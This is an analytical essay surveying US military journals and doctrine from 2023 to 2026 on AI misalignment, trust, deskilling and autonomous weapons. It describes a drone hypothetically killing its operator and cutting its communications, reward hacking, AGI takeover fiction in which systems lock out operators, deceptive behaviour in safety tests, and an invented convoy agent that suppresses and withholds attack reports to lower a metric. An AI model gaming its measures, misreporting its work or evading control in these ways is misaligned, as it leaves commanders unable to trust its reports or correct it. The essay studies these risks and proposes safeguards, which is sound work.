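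A program could learn something like this, but only under particular conditions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives scores, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. For the drone to learn to kill its operator, the simulation would have to let it hit the operator, end the refusals when the operator died, and keep awarding points afterward. The drone would also have to try the tactic by chance during training. Paul Scharre, who had helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, told DefenseScoop that programs rarely turn on their controllers out of some higher understanding. Instead, he said, they take directions literally or find loopholes in the scoring. He mentioned a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

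The drone's attack on the communication tower is the more instructive part of Hamilton's story. A penalty for killing the operator rules out one way of gaining points, but the drone would still score more if the operator's refusals never reached it. Trainers who add penalties one at a time have to anticipate every such method before the program finds it.

Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at a Georgetown research center, identified the scenario as the "alignment problem" and was glad that people like Hamilton worried about it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the scenario could not have happened as described and that the department's review of autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this." Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who had helped revise that review, thought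 the episode should increase public confidence because it showed that the department was thinking about hazards early. He offered no test results, which would be better grounds for confidence, though imagining a failure is a useful start.

Some later accounts treated the story carefully. Stratton and Kehrt, writing for the military news site The War Horse, presented it as Hamilton talking about a possibility. But a claim much like the original appeared as fact in July 2024 in Wild Blue Yonder, an online journal of the Air Force's Air University. In *Effects of AI-Enhanced Decision-Making on Air Force Doctrine*, White (2024) stated that wargames "have already shown" that AI without adequate safeguards will turn on its creators, cut its own connections or ignore commands.

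Major Matthew White did not identify the wargames. The nearest footnote cites a 2021 web article about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The article predates Hamilton's talk, and White never mentioned Hamilton, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. White also warned that a badly trained AI might lie, cheat, steal or attack its creators, citing an article on AI deception and his own science fiction novel. His essay was a finalist in the Air Force doctrine center's annual contest.

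White recommended a permanent human override, but it would do little against the rogue AI he had just described, because an AI that cuts its own connections also cuts off the override. Most of the essay is about how AI would give a commander an advantage by removing human delays, and only a few sentences near the end discuss the rogue AI.

### HAL and the battleships

In October 2023 William Eliason, the editor of *Joint Force Quarterly*, opened an issue with an editorial, *Executive Summary* (Eliason, 2023), that began with the fear of losing control of AI but soon moved on to a different fear. Above the text he ran a still from *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut faces the computer HAL 9000. He then summarized the views of Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, who had co-written a book about AI. Schmidt expected machines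 to invent a language that people could not understand, at which point "we pull the plug on them." Kissinger wanted governments and industry to agree on limits before AI got out of control.

The photograph is a poor match for Schmidt's remedy, because in the film HAL learns that the crew plan to disconnect it and kills most of them before it is disconnected.

Eliason compared Kissinger's proposal to earlier efforts at restraint, such as the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. He then asked whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, how it would affect America's military advantages, and whether an arms race had already begun. These questions are about what an enemy might do with AI. The historical comparisons lead naturally to them, because a naval treaty limits how many battleships each country has,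 and nobody at the Washington conference had to worry about battleships acting outside human control. The prizewinning essay on AI in the same issue was about military medicine.

### From a distant prospect to 2030

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), published in Marine Corps University Press's online series in February 2026, took up that difference between AI and older weapons. Zweibelson argued that nuclear weapons do only what people designed them to do, whereas AGI could change its own purpose. He opened with a story in which OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, China follows a year later through theft and reverse engineering, and Washington seizes control of the American systems. Western policy forbids any AGI to harm a human being. Prosperity follows, but the American AGI pleads for control of all US defenses, insisting that nothing else can stop its Chinese rival. On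 May 27, 2030, it takes control. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI judges an attack almost certain and responds. The two destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, returning humanity to the seventeenth century.

Both machines obey the rule against harming people because they wreck only equipment, although billions of people would presumably starve without it. The truck-readiness program described earlier likewise failed by satisfying the wording of its objective. Zweibelson did not draw this lesson, but the story illustrates misalignment better than much of his explicit argument.

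Zweibelson then sorted opinion about AI into three "tribes." "Boomers" deny that AI will become more than a tool under human control (elsewhere the word often means AI enthusiasts). "Doomers" expect catastrophe, and his main examples are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Groomers" think nobody can stop AGI but careful management could make it a blessing. He put the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, in this group.

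Zweibelson's doomer tribe combines people who expect an authoritarian state to win the race, which is a reason to go faster, with people who expect AGI itself to destroy or enslave humanity, which is a reason to slow down. Zweibelson also misreported a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom as finding that one in three experts believed in a doomer outcome. The experts had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, and a person can hold that view while expecting things to go well.

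### Would alignment techniques fail?

Zweibelson argued that engineers can still correct an AI system's behavior with present techniques, but that AGI would soon write code so alien that none of those techniques would work. Developers would then have to guess what the system might do next, with little idea whether they could still intervene.

Incomprehensible code is a weak reason for this conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. As Zweibelson noted, engineers cannot read the billions of numbers inside today's models either. Much current alignment training avoids the problem by rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones, so people need to judge what a model does rather than how it works. This method becomes unreliable when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one, or when a model behaves well only because it is being trained. AGI would make both problems more likely.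 The second problem is Bostrom's treacherous turn, and this time Zweibelson did stress that operators would be unable to detect it.

The evidence that would help him most is in an endnote, where he wrote, without citing a source, that AI systems have tried to deceive and bribe people, copy parts of themselves online, leave messages for later versions and avoid deletion. The best-known cases came from safety tests in which researchers set up situations to see whether a model would misbehave. These tests show that models can do such things, but they are poor evidence of how often models do them in ordinary use.

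Zweibelson's timetable changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 he cited an estimate of a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. He called superintelligent singletons "decades if not centuries away" and thought much of the panic about robot overlords was irrational. By 2026 he expected AGI within a decade or sooner and described 2027–30 as perhaps the most crucial period humanity would ever face, though he allowed that the estimates might be off by a decade or two.

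Several of Zweibelson's statements about what AI could not do are also out of date. The 2026 article gives the record on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions from many disciplines, as 44.4 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2 percent, with tools. Zweibelson also wrote that AI could not independently produce a competitive doctoral dissertation, and that AGI would follow quickly once it could. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is more than a doctorate requires. His short timetable for AGI therefore looks more reasonable now than it did in February, though a computer can check a proof and there is no comparable way to check a war plan.

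### Winning the race and surviving it

Zweibelson wanted the "Free World" both to win the AGI race and to avert the risk of extinction that the winner would still face. He called the outlook this requires "techno-eschatology," building on the game theorist Anatol Rapoport's name for philosophies that expect history to end in a final battle. He recommended export controls on advanced chips, sanctions, much tighter secrecy at AI companies, and building the essential infrastructure in the United States. He also discussed international enforcement, which might work because AGI seems to need large data centers that inspectors could find.

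The two aims are compatible only if the winner gets a long lead and uses it to slow down. Zweibelson supposed that the United States might reach AGI in early 2028 with China three to six months behind, and that getting from AGI to superintelligence might take less than a year. (This is inconsistent with his opening definition, which treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.) With a six-month lead, the United States could not pause for a year of safety work without letting China pass it, but with a two-year lead it could pause that long and still be ahead. Zweibelson took this reasoning from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay "Situational Awareness" argued for a lead of one or two years.

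Export controls and protection against theft could serve both aims, since they slow the rival and provide more time. But the extra time is useful only if researchers can find methods that work on AGI, and Zweibelson gave little reason to expect that. He reported Aschenbrenner's proposal to have weaker, trusted AI models guard stronger ones, then warned that a stronger model, like a clever prisoner, might win over its guards. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone, regardless of who builds it first.

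Zweibelson acknowledged that fear of China could push democracies into risks they would otherwise avoid, and that a country about to lose the race to AGI might launch a nuclear strike before its rival finished. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* shows that Chinese military writers are thinking about AGI too. Zweibelson's article ends with a second story, in which the leaders of 27 nations promise that only people will control a new AGI defense network, and a week later it locks out its operators. In both stories, governments rely on AGI for defense because they fear somebody else's. The stories read as arguments against racing, but Zweibelson did not say when a government should give up first place for the sake of safety.

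### The last order

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about control in August 2026. In *Humanity’s Last Order*, an essay for the independent outlet Small Wars Journal, he argued that AI would entirely control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and that any military that kept people in or on the loop would lose. Thousands of drone swarms would fight too fast for a human staff to follow. People would still decide whether to start a war, though systems would defend themselves without waiting for permission. Once a war began, the machines would follow the commander's intent, a document of perhaps tens of thousands of pages that would be the only order the commander gave them.

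Lacey barely treated loss of control as a danger, assuming in passing that superintelligent systems would "remain aligned." Lacey wanted military education to teach officers to write an intent that machines would not misinterpret, which makes alignment a matter of careful drafting. Sullivan had argued in 2017 that nobody can write a goal that stays right in all future conditions, and a longer document gives people more chances to contradict themselves. Lacey also expected the systems to reprogram themselves throughout the battle and perhaps to fight ten times better by the end of the first day, but nobody would have checked whether the rewritten version still followed the order.

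His case for removing people depends on the first battles being decisive, and he partly undercut it by writing that the loser might refuse to accept defeat and that both sides might run out of drones and missiles, leaving soldiers to fight on the ground. If so, a side that paused for human judgment might lose a battle without losing the war.

Others who wrote about AI and command in 2025 and 2026 were more cautious or addressed different questions. In Parameters' *Winter 2025–26* (2025), Blair Wilcox and Anthony Pfaff called for a "sober and methodical approach" to generative AI in Army decision-making. In *Losing the Loop*, a National Defense University commentary, Annett and Giordano (2026) considered what role people would play as systems became more autonomous. Lavelle (2025) did address AGI in *Steel, Sweat, and Silicon*, written for West Point's Modern War Institute, but promised "defense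 dominance" in the subtitle. The US Army War College's *From the Editor in Chief* introduces a 2026 project in which faculty panels tested whether four commercial AI systems could pass the college's capstone. Such an exam measures how well a system reasons about strategy, and a misaligned system could pass it.

JAMS published "The Singleton Paradox" in 2023. Judging by their titles, the articles on AI in its Fall 2025 issue (JAMS, 2025) present AI as an aid to planning and strategy. The issue's more speculative article is about antimatter and antigravity. In Naval War College Review (2026), Jonathan Compton wrote about AI, mass and deception in conflict, but "deception" in a naval journal usually means deceiving an enemy, rather than an AI deceiving its operators.

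The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treated misalignment as a practical obstacle. CNAS (2026) argued that AI's military usefulness had so far depended mainly on its capability, but that as models improved, it would be limited by whether people could trust them. It listed misalignment and enemy tampering as reasons they might not. Lacey's plan would require full trust before the war began, because the commander could give no further orders, including an order to cease fire.

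## What other AI risks have the journals stressed since 2023?

Lacey took trust in the machines for granted, but other military authors have asked how an officer can tell when to trust an AI system, how years of relying on one would affect the officer's own judgment, and how well AI can plan a campaign. Most of them describe AI as a faulty tool or as an adviser that people believe too readily. They only briefly discuss AI with an objective of its own, although several of their arguments lead toward that possibility.

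### Pfaff's changing account of trust

In *Trusting AI*, C. Anthony Pfaff, an Army War College ethicist, and Lowrance (2023) wanted the Army to earn trust the way doctors do. Patients accept a diagnosis they cannot check because doctors have special knowledge, answer for their mistakes and belong to a body that certifies them. Pfaff and Lowrance saw a difficulty that the builders of the atomic bomb had not faced, because most AI experts work in companies and universities. If officers only respond to what a screen shows them, without understanding how the system produced it, the expertise will stay outside the Army and the public will have less reason to trust the officers.

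Their practical proposal concerned targeting. An image-recognition system might label an object "80% tank." A controller would combine that score with the risk the commander will accept to determine which steps a person must check. The commander could adjust the machine's freedom by degrees, perhaps allowing it more against an armored division in open country and less in a town full of civilians. Pfaff thought this would also clarify who is responsible for what, because the commander would be accountable for judging the risk.

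The scheme works only if the scores are accurate. Of a hundred objects labeled "80% tank," about eighty should be tanks. A system trained on desert images might still give scores of 80 percent in a snowy forest but be right only half the time, and the controller would then relax the checks just where people needed them. As a partial remedy, Lowrance, an Army engineer, proposed that each system come with a sort of baseball card listing the data and conditions used to train it. An officer in the snow who saw only deserts on the card would know to check more.

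By late 2025 Pfaff had a particular product to judge. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, reported on Donovan, a system from the company Scale AI that Army War College staff had tried in a weeklong classified war game that May. When users asked how long a movement would take, Donovan guessed from its data instead of calculating. It reasoned poorly about geography and lost track of earlier work unless users managed its memory for it. The program that paid for the licenses could not pay for improvements, so the faults remained. Wilcox and Pfaff concluded that generative AI in its current form was "ill-suited" to helping senior leaders think about strategy. (Google's Gemini wrote the abstract, with light editing by one of the authors.)

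These were the faults of one product in mid-2025. Current systems can write and run a short program to produce a movement table, so the test is a poor guide to what a staff could buy now. The commentary's publication in Parameters is also weaker evidence of outside approval than usual, because the journal lists Pfaff as its editor in chief, although the authors thank an anonymous reviewer for one point.

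In *From Reliability to Fit* (August 2026), Pfaff argued that reliability is a good standard for a system that identifies vehicles, because someone can go and look at the vehicle. Nobody can check a plan that way, because the best plan available may still fail and another may succeed by luck. Pfaff borrowed a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle, which have a right answer, and mysteries, such as the enemy's intentions, which more data will not settle.

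Pfaff's other reason for giving up reliability as the main test was that reliable machines make people careless. He cited John Zerilli and colleagues' claim that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable. In a hypothetical case, a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and officers who have learned to distrust it catch 95, so five get through. A better system makes only ten errors, but the officers have stopped checking and all ten get through. A system that made only three errors would still be safer than either of these, even if nobody checked it.

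Pfaff therefore wanted commanders to judge the whole system of people, software and data by how well it fits its surroundings. They would check whether it picks up and presents what matters, whether its explanations are plausible, and whether the staff can act on the results in time and revise them as events unfold. Pfaff did not require the system to succeed every time, noting that predators "do not have to catch all the prey they chase." Commanders would repeat the assessment in every planning cycle and watch for drift.

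That is reasonable for frequent decisions where an army can recover from mistakes, but a corps may get only one attempt at a river crossing. Pfaff also gave no threshold at which the fit becomes too poor for a commander to continue.

Fit also depends on accurate feedback. Pfaff asked for feedback loops that keep the machine's output "aligned with mission intent," but in his account the output strays because the battlefield changes or people stop paying attention. A system that pursued some other goal and controlled the reports reaching the staff could appear to fit very well.

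### Moral deskilling

Pfaff mentioned in passing that people who rely on AI may lose skills they can't easily recover. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the Army's Command and General Staff School, made this their main subject and applied it to ethics. In their InterAgency Journal article, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, they called the danger moral deskilling.

The argument draws on Aristotle's view that people become brave by doing brave things and just by doing just things. Practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well, and people acquire it by deliberating. An officer who accepts an AI system's recommendation skips that deliberation. If this happens often enough, accepting becomes a habit and the officer's character changes. This would happen even if every recommendation were correct, and more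 accurate software might make it worse by giving officers fewer reasons to stop and disagree.

Ringquist and Thompson illustrated the pressure with reports from Gaza, where Israeli forces used an AI system called Lavender to list suspected militants. Officers reportedly treated its results as recommendations to strike within twenty seconds or less, and mainly checked whether the person was male. The list held an estimated 37,000 names, and Israeli intelligence officers put the error rate at about 10 percent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Ringquist and Thompson declined to judge whether the officers had lost any moral skill, so the case shows only conditions in which deskilling could happen.

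They didn't measure the loss either, though a staff college could. It could give two groups of majors a year of planning exercises, one with AI and one without, and then ask both groups to handle a hard case unaided. The result isn't obvious. Ringquist and Thompson noted that AI lets a staff work through more versions of a plan. A major who judges twenty AI drafts may get more practice than one who writes two.

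They advised teaching planning both with and without AI, and training officers not to over-rely on it. They reasoned that AI multiplies a soldier's ability, so a negative starting point becomes more negative. That reasoning is too simple, since a poor planner who adopts a good plan does better. Practicing without AI is still wise because, as they also argued, officers will sometimes have no access to it.

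In *Controlling Command*, an essay for the National Defense University's journal PRISM, Giordano and Annett (2026) were more concerned that people can stop feeling responsible for what they do with a machine's output when it looks precise and neutral. In a related paper, they said the danger was people mistaking AI for a human judge. They wanted AI to complement human judgment, and thought militaries should authorize systems for combat if they explain their actions clearly. But a language model can give a clear, persuasive explanation of a choice that had quite different causes, so the rule would need some way to check the explanation against what the system actually did.

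Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warned that declining to use AI can also become "ethically costly" when leaders accept harm they could have foreseen and avoided. A commander who turned down a more accurate targeting system to keep practicing moral judgment might kill civilians whom the system would have spared. Ringquist and Thompson would answer that they never opposed using AI, but they offer no way to weigh lives saved now against judgment lost over a career.

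Concern about deskilling extends beyond American military schools. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu similarly argued that soldiers acquire military virtues through repetition on the job and will lose them if autonomous weapons take over the work.

In most of this writing, AI is an adviser, and the harm comes from people deferring to it. Ringquist and Thompson called AI both a tool and a potential "trusted staff officer." They came closest to describing misalignment in a passage on autonomous weapons, where they wrote that coding errors or "unintended conclusions in its logic" could set off a chain of actions that depart from the commander's intent. They relied on a person to step in and did not consider that the machine might try to stop that person.

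### Two exercises with Donovan

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe the best-documented cases of deference in *AI Command and Staff*, published in Military Strategy Magazine. The cases come from two Army War College exercises in July 2025. Both used Donovan, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On July 18, a team in a course for theater army staff officers played a Pacific war game. The organizers discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of lessons from an earlier game. Once they allowed it, the players immediately asked the AI, Donovan, for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players saw the flaw about thirty minutes into the game, and one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf wrote that the team nearly lost because of the delay. They blamed automation bias and anchoring, the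 tendency of the first proposal people see to influence all their later ideas.

On July 1, newly trained Army strategists worked out a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, and the lead facilitator said students had been leaving it out since it faded from the news. Wilcox and Metcalf concluded that generative AI cannot reason abductively, meaning it cannot make inferences about unprecedented situations. They thought no amount of prompting would fix this.

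The Taiwan case does not support such a strong conclusion. The students left Taiwan out too, so the exercise did not reveal a weakness specific to machines. Published writing about conflict with China often mentions Taiwan, so Donovan would not have needed to go beyond its training data to raise it. Wilcox and Metcalf did not report that anyone asked Donovan what the students had missed, which would have been an easy test.

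The July 18 game is more persuasive because the organizers had tried to keep the players from relying on AI, yet one player deferred to it even though the flaw was plainly visible. But this was only one team. The article gives no result for a team working without AI, and human planners also anchor on each other's first ideas. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves called the evidence "anecdotal and experiential."

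They recommended that planners think a problem through before consulting AI, that instructors make models fail in training so officers can see how it happens, and that users stop whenever they no longer understand their own plan. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, which sets out a model of human-machine thinking tested at the college, favors deterministic AI over purely generative systems. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input. This would make calculations easier to check, but it would not correct a bad objective, so a deterministic version of the truck-readiness program would still close the repair requests every time.

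Wilcox and Metcalf opened their article with a short story in which the machine is far more assertive than Donovan. A lieutenant colonel has sixty seconds to approve a strike over the Baltics. One AI system tells her that waiting for human confirmation raises the risk by 42 percent a minute, while another drafts the strike orders without being asked. In their conclusion, they warned about AI agents carrying out tasks "misaligned to the commander's intent," but did not explain how an agent would become misaligned.

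### Ten points for a bridge

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army identified a risk in the scoring system used with COA-GPT, an experimental program at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. The staff gives the program information about the mission in words and images, and within seconds a language model proposes a course of action, or possible plan. A simulation then plays the plan out and scores it. The plan earns ten points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain, and loses ten for each friendly unit that is destroyed or retreats.

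By this measure, destroying five enemy units while losing four friendly ones earns 10 points, the same as taking a bridge without losing anybody. COA-GPT also reports casualties separately, so an alert staff would see the difference. The penalty for retreat is harder to defend, because withdrawing a unit loses as many points as having it destroyed. Pulling soldiers out of a hopeless position therefore earns no credit.

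Gallitelli compared the scores to the body counts that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own losses to please their superiors. According to a later study, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure. Gallitelli also objected that the simulation is unrealistic because it assumes that everyone's position is known exactly and gives each unit a single order at the start that nobody can change. COA-GPT lost more friendly forces than methods that kept updating their commands.

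He still wanted armies to use such programs, because a human staff has time to compare only two or three plans, while COA-GPT can produce dozens. A better version would attach estimates of confidence and risk to each plan and adapt as the battle changed. People would approve every critical decision in a confused setting such as a city, but would have only a veto in missile defense, where there is less time.

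Gallitelli considered COA-GPT's measure of success crude. As he described it, the score is assigned to a plan after the language model has written it, so a flawed score mainly misleads the staff. If engineers trained a model to raise the score, it would learn to do whatever raised it, including leaving doomed units in place. This is the alignment problem in a form familiar to the military. Gallitelli drew on Vietnam to reach it and did not use the term "alignment".

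### How close does mission command come?

Mission command is a method for getting subordinates to pursue the right goal without constant supervision. The alignment problem is broadly similar, except that the subordinate is a machine. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, described the commander's intent as guardrails for subordinates' decisions and noted that mission command requires mutual trust and shared understanding.

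Several military authors have made the connection, at least in part. Zeskind, the Army lawyer who reviewed *The Alignment Problem*, made it most directly by asking how a weapon could follow an intent that changes daily. Lacey made the intent statement the only order his machines would receive. In a 2021 student paper listed in Air University's guide *Mission Command*, Captain Nathanial Catt defined trust in military AI as the belief that it will help achieve the commander's intent when there is risk. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, an essay from INSS at the National Defense University, warned that an AI system doing something nobody programmed or anticipated "can exceed its command intent."

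Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, went further and proposed a remedy. Designers would build in rules that continuously shape the system's behavior and keep it aligned with the mission's objectives, instead of relying on a person to intervene now and then. The article in Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that no clear standard defines how much human involvement is enough. Built-in rules would ease that problem, provided the designers chose the right rules and the system followed them.

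### An agent that reduces reported attacks

An invented case shows how far the comparison holds. A colonel's convoys report 20 attacks a week on a supply road. The colonel gives an AI agent control over routes, departure times and the database in which drivers file reports, and tells it to reduce reported attacks. The agent moves some convoys to a safer road, and the number falls to 14. Then it begins sending back reports that lack exact map coordinates and holding others until a second driver confirms them. Reported attacks fall to four. The colonel, who sees only the weekly figure, reassigns half the escorts, although the convoys are still attacked 14 times a week.

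The agent did what the colonel asked. People can fail in much the same way, as units did when they falsified body counts in Vietnam. Officers are taught to prevent this by stating the purpose of an order. The colonel might have written that the forward battalions must receive their supplies with as few casualties as possible, that the staff needs prompt reports of every attack, and that the agent may change routes and timings but not the reporting rules.

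| What the agent might do | Would the intent statement prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Send incomplete reports back to the drivers | Yes, if the agent obeys. The statement forbids it and explains why the reports matter. |
| Cancel convoys on dangerous days | Partly. The battalions need supplies, but the colonel did not say how much risk a delivery is worth. |
| Schedule trips so tightly that drivers have no time to file reports | Not if the agent still wants a lower count. It has authority over timings, and the schedule looks efficient. |

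The statement of purpose is most useful for preventing misunderstanding. A current language model can work out that a colonel who wants fewer attacks does not want attacks to go unreported, and stating the purpose plainly makes the model even less likely to get this wrong.

The intent statement is much weaker against an agent that understands the purpose and pursues the count anyway. Engineers could produce such an agent by accident if they trained it for months on exercises that rewarded a falling count. The statement would show that agent which changes the colonel was likely to notice. Forbidding the tight schedule would close only one loophole, as the added penalty did in Hamilton's drone story.

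The colonel would also need a way to find out. Matei and Reed want AI to condense reports from the field, so that instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a commander gets one message about a blocked supply route and a recommended detour. This would greatly help a tired staff. But if one agent both runs the convoys and condenses the reports, the colonel sees its work only through its own summaries. Matei and Reed also suggest measuring trust by tracking how often commanders adopt the AI's recommendations, but an agent could raise that figure by recommending whatever the commander already favors.

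A count that the agent cannot edit would be better protection. The repair shop could record bullet holes, or a sergeant could call a few drivers each week. If the repair shop found damage from 14 attacks and the database showed four, the colonel would know something was wrong without having to understand the agent's reasoning.

### Where the comparison with a captain fails

A captain with the same task might also be tempted to make the figures look better, but the captain has probably traveled the road, knows some of the drivers, and could face a court-martial for falsifying reports. War on the Rocks has described mission command as relying on education and shared experience rather than rigid procedures. That shared background lets a colonel leave much out of an order. An AI system trained on human writing may know just as much about loyalty and honesty, but stating the intent more clearly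 cannot establish whether that knowledge governs what the system does.

The captain would also need clerks to send the reports back, and any of them might complain to the inspector general. An agent could do it alone. If the Army installed copies of the agent in thirty brigades, all thirty might develop the same fault in the same month, which would be unlikely to happen with thirty captains without pressure from above.

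The colonel's trust in the captain also rests on years of observed behavior, some of it when the captain did not expect anyone to check. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence about an AI system that can recognize the test. In other respects, an AI agent is easier to examine than a captain, because engineers can put it through the same week a thousand times, change the temptation each time, and record every report it handled.

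The most serious difference concerns initiative. Under mission command, subordinates should depart from their instructions when a change in the situation means those instructions no longer serve the purpose. That initiative is valuable in a captain whose aims the colonel has good reason to trust, but it would let an AI agent act on aims that nobody has established. Mission command therefore assumes the trust that alignment researchers are trying to justify, and Pritchard made the same assumption in 2019. Until researchers can justify that trust, a colonel could reasonably let the agent choose the routes but deny it access to the reporting database.

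## What does military doctrine say about AI risk?

An Air Force officer deciding how much authority to give an AI agent could consult *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on April 8, 2025. The Air Force describes the note as "authoritative and informational, but not directive." An Airman can cite it when arguing about a plan, and a commander who ignores it ought to have a reason but is not disobeying an order.

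### The Air Force's list of dangers

The note's section on risk starts with rivals' investment in AI, followed by the danger that AI will lower the threshold for conflict, which Allen and Husain had raised in 2018. The third risk is access to data, which an AI system needs both to learn a task and to perform it. The fourth is poisoned data. An enemy who added mislabeled pictures to a training set could cause a targeting system to classify one model of tank as a truck, and the fault might go unnoticed until that tank appeared.

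The last item on the list is trust. The U.S. Air Force worries that a loss of trust in AI will "inhibit its adoption." That concern is reasonable when the AI is trustworthy, since a crew that ignores an accurate warning system after one false alarm will miss real warnings. But distrust can also be correct. At the Army War College, the players who accepted Donovan's plan nearly lost their game because they trusted it too much. A staff that sees falling trust mainly as an obstacle to adoption may try to reassure people before it looks for a fault.

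The listed risks include rivalry, escalation, unreliability and enemy tampering. A system that works properly but pursues the wrong goal appears only in the note's appendix of questions.

### A consensus about AGI

The U.S. Air Force wrote that AGI does not exist and reported a consensus that today's capabilities cannot produce it, but still asked Airmen to consider AGI. It was more open to the subject than Pritchard, who left human-level AI out of his 2019 study because it did not exist.

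"Consensus" was too strong a word even in April 2025. A month earlier, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, had published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, but about one in four did not. The question also covered only existing methods, and a researcher could doubt those while expecting somebody to invent a better one soon.

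Forecasts of the date varied much more. Several heads of AI companies expected AGI within a few years, though they had a commercial interest in saying so. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast was a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. Armed forces routinely prepare for events with a probability well below 10 percent.

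The claim is also outdated. The abilities AI models have gained since then do not prove that present methods lead to AGI, but they make a confident denial much harder to defend. By December 2026, the note's description of "today's" capabilities will be 20 months old.

### How much error is tolerable?

The note uses the familiar terms human in, on or out of the loop for three ways of dividing work between people and machines. If software estimates how much fuel each tanker aircraft should carry for other planes, a planner in the loop would approve every figure before it goes to the fuel depot, one on the loop could only veto figures, and one out of the loop could not intervene.

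The U.S. Air Force calls for more human judgment in missions that can tolerate fewer errors. This rule is incomplete but sensible, because a wrong fuel figure usually wastes some fuel, while a wrong target kills people.

The rule works best when errors are random. Suppose the software plans 200 flights a month, each of which should carry 10 tons for other aircraft, and the planners can tolerate an error of half a ton per flight. If each figure is typically off by half a ton, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, most of the errors cancel. The monthly total will typically be off by about 7 tons (half a ton times the square root of 200).

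Now suppose that engineers trained the software on a score that penalized running short but not waste. With this slightly wrong goal, the software might learn to add half a ton to every flight, and over 200 flights a month the tankers would carry 100 tons too much. Each figure would still be within the tolerance, so the rule would still call for little human judgment, and a planner who checked flights one at a time would see nothing alarming.

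A more capable system could create a worse problem. To apply the rule, a commander needs to know how often the system goes wrong, and that figure usually comes from tests. If the system behaved well only during tests, its measured error rate would be misleadingly low, and the commander would relax the checks on the system that most needed them.

The rule protects better where the tolerance for error is close to zero, because a person then judges every case, regardless of why the machine might be wrong. It is weakest for routine tasks where the system has wide access. The fuel software may need little supervision if it can only send a number to a depot, but it needs more if it can also edit the depot's records. Commanders would do better to consider what a system can access and how easily they could undo its actions, as well as how much error the task can tolerate.

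### Control lost to whom?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is binding and much older than the doctrine note. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." CNAS (2023) pointed out in an annotated copy that the department kept this phrase when it reissued the directive as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

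Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 version nor the 2023 version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also objected that the department had replaced "shall," which indicates a legal obligation, with "will." The second objection is weaker. The 2012 version already used "will" for its testing rules, and the 2023 version uses "must" where it requires senior officials to approve a weapon, so the change may be only stylistic.

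In the policy section of its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense called for weapons robust enough to prevent "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties," such as a hacker who takes over a drone. The enclosures usually omit "to unauthorized parties." Without those words, the phrase would also cover a weapon that no person controlled. The department probably meant this as shorthand, because the enclosure on testing refers to the policy paragraph with the full wording. In 2023 the department replaced the phrase with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system."

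Both versions are therefore mainly about control passing to someone else. Some of the other changes are more useful against a system with its own goal.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behavior | Testers must analyze emergent behavior that complex operating environments cause. | Testers must analyze emergent behavior, whatever its cause. |
| Correction | The department must retest a weapon after changing it. | It must also show before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. |
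| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not start choosing its own targets. | This separate rule is gone, but a weapon designed to choose its own targets generally needs senior approval. |
| AI ethics | The directive predates the department's AI principles. | AI in weapons must follow the five principles of 2020. |

In 2012, the testing rule required testers to look for surprises that arose when a weapon was used on a complicated battlefield. After a subtle change to the rule, testers in 2023 could use it to look for behavior a weapon had learned in training, such as firing early because the simulation had rewarded speed.

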